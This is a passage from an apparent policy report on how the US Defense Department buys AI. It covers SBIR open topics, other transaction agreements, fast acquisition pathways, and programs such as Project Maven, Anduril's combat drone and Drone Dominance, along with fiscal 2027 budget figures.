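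Some conventional topics are less specific than others, so the team could test the effect of specificity without including the open program. They measured how much the proposals for each topic differed from one another, and classed the most varied third of topics as less specific. Winning one of these raised a firm's chance of a patent by about 4 percentage points, while winning a more specific topic lowered it by about 3. The difference was weaker for defense contracts, and was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for firm characteristics. There was no difference for venture funding.

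Finally, they looked at 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before 2018 and then tried an open one. These firms were older and larger, and nearly half won defense contracts afterwards. Even so, winning an open award raised their chance of a contract by about 15 points. Their chance of getting venture funding rose by about 6 points, which could be random variation.

So the investment effect probably depends on attracting the sort of firm that investors like, but the effect on defense contracts does not seem to. The second finding matters more to a military buyer.

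The tests cannot separate the effect of open topics from the effects of the other changes that came with them. Firms that won open awards had to find a customer inside the Air Force, while winners of conventional awards worked on topics that usually came from a laboratory. Some of the benefit may come from the search for a buyer. If so, a service could also get it with specified topics, provided the office that writes the topic will also buy the product.

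Navy commands write SBIR topics with the program offices that would use the result, according to the Department of the Navy's *DON FY 23 SBIR Year in Review*, and the Navy's Phase III contracts passed $1 billion for the second year running. That total does not prove that this approach works, since some of the firms would have won contracts without SBIR. But Howell and colleagues studied only the Air Force, and their results may not hold for a service that plans the purchase when it writes the topic.

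Congress has nevertheless adopted the Air Force's model in a 2022 law that requires every part of the Department of Defense with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year. But the label is a poor guide to how broad a topic is. GAO found that over a third of the topics three agencies had labeled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open topics.

### What the study can say about military AI

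The study measures military adoption by defense contracts, which need not be for the technology the award funded. One example in the study is Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones. It won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. A short feasibility report is unlikely to have led to a rocket contract in two months, so Aevum was probably already talking to the buyer. Comparing companies that narrowly won awards with those that narrowly lost should remove the effect of such coincidences on average, but it does not show which technologies the military went on to use.

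The measure may also understate the success of conventional topics, because it covers only contracts that the government signs directly. A small firm's new coating, for example, would often reach an aircraft through a large contractor, either as a part or under a license, and the firm would then count as having sold nothing. CSIS argues that licensing or selling a technology to a bigger company is the best outcome for some SBIR firms. The 2026 law orders the government to start recording subcontracts that use SBIR technology, which should eventually show how much the study missed.

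None of the study's outcomes measures whether a product is safe or useful in combat. If the vehicle software raised thousands of false alarms, its maker could still patent it, raise money and sell it to a second service. The scoring for open topics included technical merit, but it took place before there was a product to test.

The results are also not specific to AI, and the awards end in 2019. The groups that the team built from proposal wording give a rough idea of the AI-related work that firms were offering at the time. In one group, the most common words are "algorithm", "sensor", "software", "image" and "processing", which fits the vehicle-recognition example well. Other groups concern networks, information tools for users, and training. "Learning", "intelligence" and "autonomous" are not among the five most common words in any of the 25 groups. A small firm today may well start from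 a general model that another company trained, which makes a first prototype much cheaper and may let the firm do more with a $50,000 award. Starting from such a model also makes it easier for a firm to describe almost any software as AI.

The AI awards made since then are hard to count. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) names AI among the areas where the programs can contribute. But when Congress ordered better award data in 2026, it added fields for each award's phase and type but not its technology. Anyone who wants a total has to search topics and abstracts for keywords, and the result will depend heavily on which keywords they choose.

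Other research mostly fits the Air Force results. Howell (2017) found large gains from the Department of Energy's Phase I SBIR awards and none from its Phase II awards. The department's topics cover whole fields, such as underground energy technologies, and the gains came from firms new to the program. In 2019 about half of the department's award money went to firms without a recent award, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense. Santoleri and colleagues (2022) found that European research grants also raised investment and patenting, but they attribute the gains more to the money than to the endorsement. The Air Force's open awards are so small that endorsement or contact with a customer more likely explains their effects.

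### The lapse and the 2026 law

Congress let the program's legal authority expire on September 30, 2025, which left agencies unable to issue new calls for proposals or commit new funds. Senator Ed Markey wanted to extend the old law for a year and reform it later, while Senator Joni Ernst wanted the reforms first. Both houses passed a compromise in March 2026, and President Trump signed it as *Public Law 119–83* (2026) on April 13. The law extends the program to September 2031 and lets agencies spend leftover 2026 money in 2027.

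The gap lasted more than six months. At $400,000 a month, the twenty-person firm in the earlier example would have needed about $2.6 million to wait it out. Major General Stephen Purdy, then in charge of buying for the Space Force, said he was "very concerned", partly because investors see SBIR awards as a sign of government interest. If Howell and colleagues are right, this loss fell mainly on firms waiting for open topics. A firm that missed a conventional round lost the award money but probably few later defense sales.

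The biggest change in the law is a new type of Phase II award, the strategic breakthrough award, worth up to $30 million over at most four years. A firm must have won at least one earlier Phase II award and must match the new one dollar for dollar with new money from private investors or government programs outside SBIR. The Department of Defense also requires that at least a fifth of the match come from the department itself, and that a senior acquisition official commit to putting the product in the department's multi-year spending plan. That commitment addresses the wait for a budget line. It also means that the largest awards will go to products a service already wants, even if they were first funded under an open topic.

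Sources disagree about how much money is available. The Congressional Research Service describes the limit as 0.5 percent of an agency's SBIR funds, which at the Department of Defense would be about $13 million a year, less than half of one full $30 million award. But the statute sets the limit at 0.5 percent of the agency's entire budget for outside research. If the $3 billion in awards in 2023 was the required 3.65 percent for the two programs, that budget was about $82 billion and the limit is roughly $410 million, enough for 13 full awards a year. According to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!*, a trade article, the department plans to use SBIR money for at most $15 million of each $30 million contract, which would allow about 27 awards.

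Up to $410 million a year, a sixth of the department's SBIR money, could go to a couple of dozen firms. The same amount would pay for nearly 500 ordinary Phase II awards. Few studies help in choosing between the two. Howell and colleagues found no effect from Phase II, but they could test only conventional awards, which were far smaller.

### Do investors end up choosing?

Soon after open topics began, the Air Force offered Phase II applicants up to $750,000 to match money they had raised elsewhere. About one in five applied for a private match. Around half of all Phase II applicants won awards, including every one that had raised venture capital in the year after Phase I.

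That perfect record may mean that investors and evaluators recognized the same good firms, or that evaluators followed investors, since the evaluators counted venture money as evidence of commercial potential. Howell and colleagues found that matching did not create most of the venture funding, because most winners that raised it never used a match. They did not test whether matching changed which technologies the Air Force chose.

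There is a good argument for letting investors have some influence, because they lose their own money if they are wrong, and a product that also has civilian customers faces competition that a purely military one does not. Howell and colleagues found that open awards had larger effects on firms outside the aerospace and defense industry. But investors have little interest in products that only an army would buy, such as the software that picks out towed guns, or perhaps tools for testing whether a drone's recognition model still works in snow.

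The 2026 law makes some allowance for this. Agencies should consider, among other things, whether private investment is neglecting a technology, and government money can cover the whole match. But the service pays much more when private investors don't contribute. Suppose two firms each qualify for a $10 million breakthrough award. One makes software that counts trucks, which ports also want, so investors supply $8 million of the match and the army adds the minimum of $2 million. The other makes software that finds only towed guns, and the army has to supply all $10 million. With $10 million, an office could back five firms like the first or one like the second.

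## Do fast-track authorities change what is bought and who sells it?

SBIR awards are small compared with what the Department of Defense spends through its faster buying routes. In fiscal 2023 it committed almost $16 billion through OTAs alone, according to *Other Transactions (OTs)*, an analysis by GovSpend, which sells federal spending data.

Four routes matter most for AI. A commercial solutions opening is a way to ask for offers and choose among them, an OTA is a type of agreement, and the middle tier and the software pathway are acquisition pathways. Because these routes cover different parts of a purchase, one program can use several at once.

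### Other transaction agreements

Congress first allowed OTAs in 1989, for research at a single agency, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. An office that uses one skips the FAR's formal steps for choosing a winner. Officials can edit a draft agreement with a company, which the FAR generally restricts during a competition. They can leave out the cost accounting standards, which set how a contractor calculates its costs. The law firm PilieroMazza points out in *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting* that OTAs also fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers the government's rights in inventions it has paid for. The department's usual requirements for rights in software and technical data do not apply either, so the maker of the vehicle-recognition software could bargain harder over who owns the retrained model.

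Officials can agree to unusual terms. In September 2026 the department signed a $100 million OTA with a venture studio, a company that starts other companies, to test shared office services. The department will pay vendors only for the costs they eliminate, according to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026).

A prototype OTA must meet one of four conditions. Usually, at least one "nontraditional" contractor participates significantly in the work. Otherwise, all the significant participants must be small or nontraditional, industry must share the cost, or a senior official must find that the circumstances are exceptional.

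A company counts as "nontraditional" if it has not worked under the full cost accounting standards in the past year, so the label covers large, established firms such as Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca. More than 90 percent of defense contractors meet this test, as Hart (2026) notes in *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform*. A large defense company can also hold an OTA if a nontraditional subcontractor supplies a key part.

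According to a September 2025 GAO study, the Defense Department committed $62.9 billion through other transaction agreements (OTAs) from fiscal 2021 through 2024, 90 percent of it for prototypes. About 94 percent of the total went to agreements with a significant nontraditional participant, but the department did not know how much those participants received.

Ten vendors received $35.9 billion, or 57 percent of all OTA money. That figure makes the market look more concentrated than it is, because four of the ten are consortium managers. These organizations, mostly nonprofits, run groups of hundreds of companies and pass most of the money on to members. The managers received $24.5 billion, and the other six vendors received $11.4 billion, or 18 percent of all OTA money. Four of those six are large defense contractors, which may also have received money through the consortia. That amount is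 hard to calculate because about one in six of the consortium records that GAO checked named the manager instead of the company doing the work.

### Into production without a second competition

The department's background-investigation system is an example of a prototype OTA leading to a production OTA. In 2018 the department awarded a prototype OTA for software to support background checks at most federal agencies and more than 13,000 other organizations. It planned to have the whole system running in 2019, but the work fell behind. In 2021 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency awarded a production OTA for it.

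Production OTAs are awarded only as follow-ons to prototypes, so no other company could bid for this one. The 2018 prototype competition had in effect decided who would get the production money three years later. By April 2025 the agency had committed $324 million to the award, and GAO had found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. A prototype can also qualify for a follow-on award even if the full system is two years late.

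Most of the large weapons programs GAO reviewed were not planning to take this route. Of 18 Army and Space Force systems that had used prototype OTAs, 10 had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production. Two planned to use the follow-on right, two would keep buying satellites through new prototype agreements, and four had not decided.

Officials gave GAO several reasons for returning to standard contracts under the FAR. Generally, only the government can end a standard contract on its own, but some OTAs let either side do so. Standard contracts also give officials more data on a company's costs. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better price with that data. Army leaders told some program staff that their systems were too expensive for an OTA.

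The 18 systems are missiles, air defenses, artillery and satellites, and GAO did not choose them to represent the whole department. By contrast, the department has mostly used production OTAs for software, information systems and commercial products adapted for military use, and military AI often fits that description. The four $200 million agreements with AI companies in 2025 were also OTAs, but for prototypes.

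The department cannot say how often prototypes lead to production under standard contracts. The federal contract database marks production OTAs but has no reliable way to mark standard contracts that grew out of prototypes. Officials considered changing the database but dropped the idea because it was not a priority.

OTAs are not always quick. The awards in GAO's sample took one to 16 months, and the department's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, since every term is negotiable.

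### Commercial solutions openings

With a commercial solutions opening, an office can publish a general call for innovative commercial products, without a detailed specification, and have reviewers judge the proposals. The method is meant for start-ups and other companies that do not usually sell to the military, according to the Federal Times article *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo*. An opening can lead to a standard contract or an other transaction agreement (OTA). Software that a company already sells is easy to buy this way. A product that only an army would want, such as a program for finding towed guns, is harder to buy this way because the company has to present it as commercial.

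The recorded sums are small. Palantir won $27 million through commercial solutions openings in fiscal 2025, 40 percent of the unclassified total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That puts the total at about $68 million, which is probably an undercount because officials may record an opening that ends in an other transaction agreement (OTA) only as an OTA. Still, Palantir, the largest recorded winner under a method designed for newcomers, had been selling to the Army for years.

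### The middle tier of acquisition

The middle tier, which requires fewer reviews, has two tracks. A rapid prototyping program has five years to show a working system in realistic conditions. A rapid fielding program must start production within six months and finish delivery within five years. Under department policy, the pathway is for technology mature enough to meet those deadlines, but there is no minimum maturity level.

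In its July 2026 assessment of the costliest weapons programs, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that had entered the middle tier pathway since 2018 did so with immature technology. GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the programs' technology was at level 3 or 4. Among the programs on the pathway now, seven of eight still had technologies that needed more development. GAO concluded that programs using the pathway "are not delivering fieldable capabilities faster".

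Middle-tier programs vary widely in speed. The F-15EX fighter entered the middle tier with mature technology and reached full production within five years. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years from entering the middle tier to its first usable aircraft.

GAO found that difficult projects lack another way to mature their technology, which suggests that officials put them on the fast pathway for that reason. It recommended that the department admit only mature technology to the pathway or develop the rest separately, and the department agreed. GAO's evidence does not prove that the pathway slowed any program, because new technology takes time under any rules and GAO assessed only very expensive programs, few of which resemble AI software.

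The five-year limit suits the vehicle-recognition software, which needs a good data set and a rugged laptop, but is a poor fit for a new kind of sensor.

### The software acquisition pathway

The Defense Department created the software pathway in 2020. Any program that develops software can use it, including one that develops the software part of a weapon. Programs on the pathway sign agreements in which users commit to take part in development. These programs can put new features into service within six months, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

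The software pathway is the easiest route for AI that needs regular retraining, because the program does not have to treat each new version as a new purchase. It helps much less when the software must wait for a new aircraft or radar to be ready. The public has less evidence on its results than on the middle tier's, because GAO's annual weapons assessment excludes software pathway programs.

The best argument for the pathway may be a program that used the older process. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on software to control its GPS satellites, then canceled it in April 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback and that its list of unsolved problems was growing.

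### A headset with a $21.9 billion ceiling

The Army's augmented-reality headset program, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), used two of the four authorities, the middle tier for the program and an OTA for the contract. The Army wanted to give infantry a display, sensors and a small computer to help them find targets and see their surroundings. In 2018 it began working with Microsoft, which adapted a headset it already sold.

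In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA for headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion, as a follow-on award without a second competition. By April 2025 the Army had committed only about $1.4 billion, or 6 percent of the maximum. But a rival considering its own headset would have seen that the Army had a supplier for the next ten years.

Soldiers disliked the first version in operational tests. The Army did not run operational tests on the second, but it bought both in quantity. An Army evaluation reported that they were hard to wear and worked no better than the equipment soldiers already had. A third version was supposed to be more comfortable and to work better in low light. The Army tested it in late 2024 and early 2025 and then decided not to produce it.

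In April 2025 the Army approved a transfer of the agreement from Microsoft to Anduril. The Army kept 400 third-version headsets to help design a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, which began as a new prototyping program. The older headsets lack a modular design, so the Army cannot update them or reuse their parts. GAO puts the program's cost at $1.8 billion, including development, or about $180,000 for each of the nearly 10,000 headsets going into storage.

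GAO credits the program with collecting feedback from soldiers from the start, but found that it did not do enough with it. The Army bought thousands of headsets before it had good test results. The OTA and the middle tier did not require this, but they removed reviews at which someone might have objected. The flexible ceiling also made it easier to back out, and the Army stopped after spending a small part of the planned sum.

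The Army signed a prototype other transaction agreement in 2019 for a longer-range howitzer, found that the barrel and turret could not withstand repeated firing, and canceled the work in 2023 without starting production.

### The 2025 orders and the spending that followed

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). The memo made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development, and made commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements (OTAs) the defaults on that pathway. It applied to programs still in planning and barred the services from adding their own restrictions. In April, President Trump signed an executive order that gave first preference to commercial products and a general preference to OTAs. The department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy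 of November 2025 made commercial products the default for all its buying.

These orders did not change the laws behind the authorities. An OTA must still involve research or a prototype, so officials cannot simply use one to buy finished software. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit MITRE, recommends that Congress remove that condition for commercial products and notes that NASA and several other agencies already have such freedom. When GAO asked contracting officials about a similar bill, they said it could attract more nontraditional firms but would leave no prototyping phase to check whether the technology met military needs.

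In December 2025 GovWin, a market research service for contractors, published *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, which found "no real increase" in the use of either tool and called the March order apparently stillborn. It compared January to March 2025 with April to June. OTA actions, which include changes to existing agreements, rose from 1,849 to 2,069. They had risen from 1,879 to 1,979 over the same months a year earlier. GovWin reported the 2025 increase as 118, but it is 220 by GovWin's own totals, more than twice the previous year's increase of 100. The services' combined OTA spending rose by about 5 percent. Recorded spending through commercial solutions openings fell, and the Navy's fell to zero.

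One quarter is too short for a fair test, since the memo covered only programs that had not yet started work. Figures for the full year give a better picture:

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense spending through OTAs | $15.8 billion | $18.2 billion | $17.9 billion |
| OTA awards for information technology | 2,125 | 2,590 | 2,797 |

The first row is from GovSpend and the second is from GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). Spending fell 2 percent in the year of the memo, while the department's unclassified contract spending rose 9.3 percent to $521 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026). Officials signed more technology agreements, but the increase was less than half the previous year's. OTA spending on AI and machine learning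 was below its fiscal 2023 peak of $1.3 billion.

Most of the growth in OTAs came earlier. The United States Studies Centre's *Here's one way that the Pentagon is buying drones faster* reports that the department recorded 586 OTA actions in 2017 and 8,159 in 2025. Fiscal 2026 may look different. *Space Force Eyes 6 More OTAs to Advance Space Combat Power* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Space Force signed seven OTAs for a single portfolio in May and June and planned six more in July, bringing its commitments there to over $500 million. The department releases its contract data with a delay of about 90 days, so full-year figures should not be available before the end of December 2026.

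### Are the sellers changing?

Hart found that purchases under the FAR's rules for commercial products made up 16 to 20 percent of defense spending in nearly every year since 2012, and 19 percent in fiscal 2025. Nontraditional firms received about a quarter of the money throughout. She works at Palantir, which benefits when the military buys commercial software, and she wants the department to buy more of it. She acknowledges that her commercial figure leaves out many products from nontraditional firms.

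Yearly totals reflect changes in buying slowly because only about a fifth of the money is available for new purchases. Hart estimates that 38.5 percent of that new spending in fiscal 2025 was commercial, twice the overall share. At that rate, the overall share would rise gradually for years even if officials changed nothing else.

The large OTA winners include some new names. Microsoft and AstraZeneca were the only nontraditional firms among GAO's top ten for 2021 to 2024. GovSpend's list for fiscal 2025 included Anduril, with $375 million, and Saronic, which makes autonomous boats, with $245 million. Federal spending on 100 national security companies backed by venture capital or private equity rose 22 percent that year to $4.3 billion, according to an industry group's count reported in Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25*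 (2026). That is still less than 1 percent of the department's contract spending.

The fast routes have probably changed who gets a first agreement more than who gets most of the money. Some of the evidence on first agreements comes from the buyers. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that OTAs had attracted and kept firms that would not otherwise have worked with the agency. Other officials credited nontraditional firms with new approaches to software and specialized parts such as optics for lasers.

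### Ready to demonstrate

Speed matters especially in AI because a model can be out of date before a standard competition ends. Officials told GAO that companies typically had three to six months to submit a proposal under the FAR, and one to two months under an OTA. Small companies can also afford a short competition more easily than a long one.

A short competition favors firms whose products are already well developed. Suppose two firms want to supply an army with vehicle-recognition software. One has a polished product that finds 90 percent of vehicles on dry plains and 60 percent in forest. The other has a rough product and plans to collect forest footage for a year, after which it expects to find 88 percent in both places. In a six-week competition with a live demonstration on plains, the first firm will almost certainly win. If its prototype then succeeds on the same terms, the army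 can give it an order for forty brigades without considering the second firm again. The army could avoid this by showing both firms forest video at the start, which would add perhaps a few weeks.

The two sides of the debate often focus on different risks. Kwastel and Murphy observe that the 2025 directives all push companies to pay for as much development and testing as possible. If a commercial product fails before anyone buys it, the company's investors lose the money. In return, the buyer takes on other risks, because it knows less about the seller's costs, may have a partner who can leave, and relies more on tests that the seller designed. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) also reports that in fiscal 2025 the three military departments paid $97 billion to companies that won nearly all their business from a service without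 competition, 57 percent more than the year before.

A careful official can write most of the missing protections into an OTA, including rights to cost data, limits on withdrawal, and tests that the army runs itself, but this takes experience. Officials from one part of the department told GAO that they had turned down some requests for production OTAs because they had too few experienced staff to handle them.

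## Which AI capabilities have these pathways produced?

In 2017, the Department of Defense had too much drone video to watch. That April, Deputy Secretary Robert Work's memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) set up a small team to use software to review some of it.

### Project Maven, from video alerts to targeting

Work first told the team to field software that finds and classifies objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State and alerts analysts to them. He wanted the algorithms fitted into existing programs of record in 90-day sprints, and he wanted monthly reports. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and $70 million, according to *Project Maven*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, told a Department of War reporter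 in 2017 that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Work's memo set no limit on missed objects or false alarms.

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main company soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The product then grew well beyond video. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's platform, puts many sources of intelligence on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024. The software marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user can then compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. The system now also includes commercial language models.

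Maven moved toward target lists and approval screens, like the software for the five-minute strike chain described earlier. Cukor has said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

The best public measure of the gain comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Both figures measure speed and volume, not how many of the targets were the right ones.

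In May 2024 the department gave Palantir a five-year contract for Maven with a ceiling of $480 million, at first for five of the US regional and functional commands. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record by the end of September. Palantir had announced in 2024 that Maven was already a program of record at the intelligence agency that handles satellite imagery. Feinberg's order concerned the software platform and moved its management to the department's AI office.

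The budget line that pays for most of this had about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The department asked for more than $2 billion for 2027 and plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would pay for more people to have access to the Maven Smart System. That one-year amount exceeds the ceiling on Palantir's contract through 2029, so the department would have to raise the ceiling again or buy through another contract.

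Maven took almost nine years to go from a memo to a program of record, and it had tens of thousands of users before then. A senior official backed it and the AI office paid for the licenses, which got it through the long wait that stops many smaller companies. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would probably have grown less as a program of record. She also said that its informal status left the services without organized training or enough computing power. The lack of structure helps explain why the public record contains so few performance requirements for such an important system.

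### Anduril, from a small award to a combat aircraft

Anduril started in 2017 with venture capital and won its open SBIR award two years later. By the end of 2023 its contracts with the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command had reached at least $756 million, according to Howell and colleagues. In April 2024 the Air Force picked it and General Atomics, an established drone maker, over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build prototypes of the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters.

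Anduril's aircraft began ground tests in April 2025 and first flew that October. On June 17, 2026, General Atomics and Anduril won contracts for final development and production of a total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). Anduril calls this the fastest path from prototype to production for a fighter in more than 50 years (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production for U.S. Air Force*).

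The small award did not pay for the jet's design. Blue Force Technologies, a North Carolina company, began developing the aircraft, called Fury, in 2019. Anduril bought the company in 2023, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). The same article repeats the claim that Fury went from a blank sheet to its first takeoff in only 556 days, which is about the time between the April 2024 award and the October 2025 flight. Counting from 2019, the aircraft took about six years.

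The award may still have helped. Open awards raise a firm's chance of later defense contracts on average, and a company with defense sales can raise the money to buy another company. But nobody can observe what Anduril would have done without its award, and a well-funded start-up that wanted to sell to the military would surely have kept trying.

General Atomics also had a head start because it based its bid on the XQ-67A, an experimental aircraft it had already built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman paid for its own candidate and did not win a production contract. Northrop's spending is a real case of the arithmetic in the vehicle software example.

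Much of the AI in these aircraft is in the software that flies them, which the Air Force is buying separately. Six other companies will compete to supply it. This lets the Air Force replace the software without replacing the aircraft, at least in principle, and lets software companies enter the market without building a jet.

### Replicator and the programs that replaced it

In 2023 the department announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025 the program was struggling. It had critics in Congress and lacked a permanent home and steady funding. Late that year the department dissolved it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One's opinion piece *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026.

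A second effort, Drone Dominance, started in 2025 with about $1 billion from that year's tax and spending law. DAWG works on larger attack drones and Drone Dominance buys smaller ones, according to a senior official's remarks reported by Breaking Defense. The same article says small drones suit the short distances of the front in Ukraine, while most military experts think the Pacific calls for larger drones with a longer range. The department opened Drone Dominance by asking industry for more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the goal as more than 200,000 by 2027.

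The program buys drones through repeated competitions called Gauntlets. Companies bring finished drones, military operators fly them, and the resulting ranking determines which companies get orders and how large the orders are. After the first Gauntlet, early in 2026, eleven companies received orders for between 1,500 and 3,000 drones each. They were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

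The companies did not manage it. More than five months later, on August 25, the program's tracker showed that 13,440 of 22,320 drones had been delivered and only three companies had finished. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors. US law bars the military from using Chinese parts, which Russian and Ukrainian factories rely on. Officials knew about the shortage and meant the orders to give American parts makers a reason to expand. One company, Neros, delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and got a bonus order for 2,000 more.

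In the second, harder Gauntlet, operators flew 23 drone models from 19 companies on 1,858 flights. The department now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

Deliveries to the forces so far look different from what the announcements would suggest. The office in charge of uncrewed systems sent more than 25,000 systems to Central Command in 2026, at a cost of about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), which reprints a department release. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, while only about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were boats and underwater vehicles.

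It is also unclear how much AI these purchases contain. A person normally steers a first-person-view drone using video from its camera. The results officials announced for the Gauntlets cover range, flights and rankings, so they may not show whether a drone can finish an attack by itself after losing its radio link.

### Where the money goes

The fiscal 2027 budget request is the best current guide to the overall picture. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts AI and joint command systems in one group ($58.5 billion), autonomous and remotely operated vehicles in another ($54.0 billion) and defenses against drones in a third ($20.6 billion). Together they total about $133 billion, but much of that depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill, called a reconciliation bill, in addition to the normal spending bills. The last column below excludes the drone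 and computing money that depends on that bill.

| Category | Request, $ billions | Share | Without the separate bill, $ billions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles | 54.0 | 41% | 14.8 |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 35% | 0 |
| Defenses against drones | 20.6 | 15% | 6.2 |
| AI built into existing systems and workflows | 6.8 | 5% | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and a related fires network | 2.3 | 2% | 2.3 |
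| AI research and development | 2.2 | 2% | 2.2 |
| Other AI and joint command | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |

The AI figures in the last column are upper limits, because the separate bill also includes $2.9 billion in smaller AI items that may be counted in those rows.

On these figures, drones and defenses against them take more than half the money with or without the bill. The main targeting and decision-support systems take about 2 percent of the full request, or about 7 percent without the bill. These systems are cheap because they are software, so their share of the money is a poor measure of their importance. Maven, at about 2 percent, may affect more military decisions than all the drones.

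The table has no separate row for office tools or testing. The department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, falls under AI, and the $6.8 billion for building AI into systems covers both military and business uses. In the overview book, the department promises resources to evaluate AI tools and to test new autonomous systems "to expedite delivery", but gives no amount. Individual programs certainly include some testing money, but readers can't tell from the totals whether it is 1 percent or 10.

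The drone figures overstate the amount of AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, which is separate from and much larger than the billion-dollar purchase program of the same name. The part closest to AI, collaborative autonomy, would get $4.5 billion, or 8 percent. The rest would go to buying drones and signaling demand to industry ($16.9 billion), defenses against drones ($14.4 billion), logistics under attack ($13.5 billion), and training and support ($4.3 billion).

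The totals also miss some military AI. Goussac and Boulanin point out that militaries usually buy it as a component of something else, such as a sensor, a navigation system or a maintenance tool. Software that sorts radar signals in a fighter may therefore count as air power. Their definition of military AI excludes office and logistics uses, so a count based on it would differ again. The department also labels the same $20.6 billion figure inconsistently. The overview book gives it for defenses against drones, while the slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) give it for autonomous systems outside the Drone Dominance request.

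The previous year's request, for fiscal 2026, was the first to give autonomy its own category, which makes it easier to interpret but narrower. Of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy, $9.4 billion (70 percent) was for aerial vehicles and only $210 million for ground systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

Congress has so far shown little sign of agreeing to the larger sums. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that DAWG's request rose from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reports that none of the spending bills included the reconciliation money. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG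 $1 billion. The other $53.6 billion of the request depended on the separate reconciliation bill, so the committee seems to have funded the ordinary part and left the rest. By September 3, Congress had not passed either of the main defense bills for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Ukraine pays units in points

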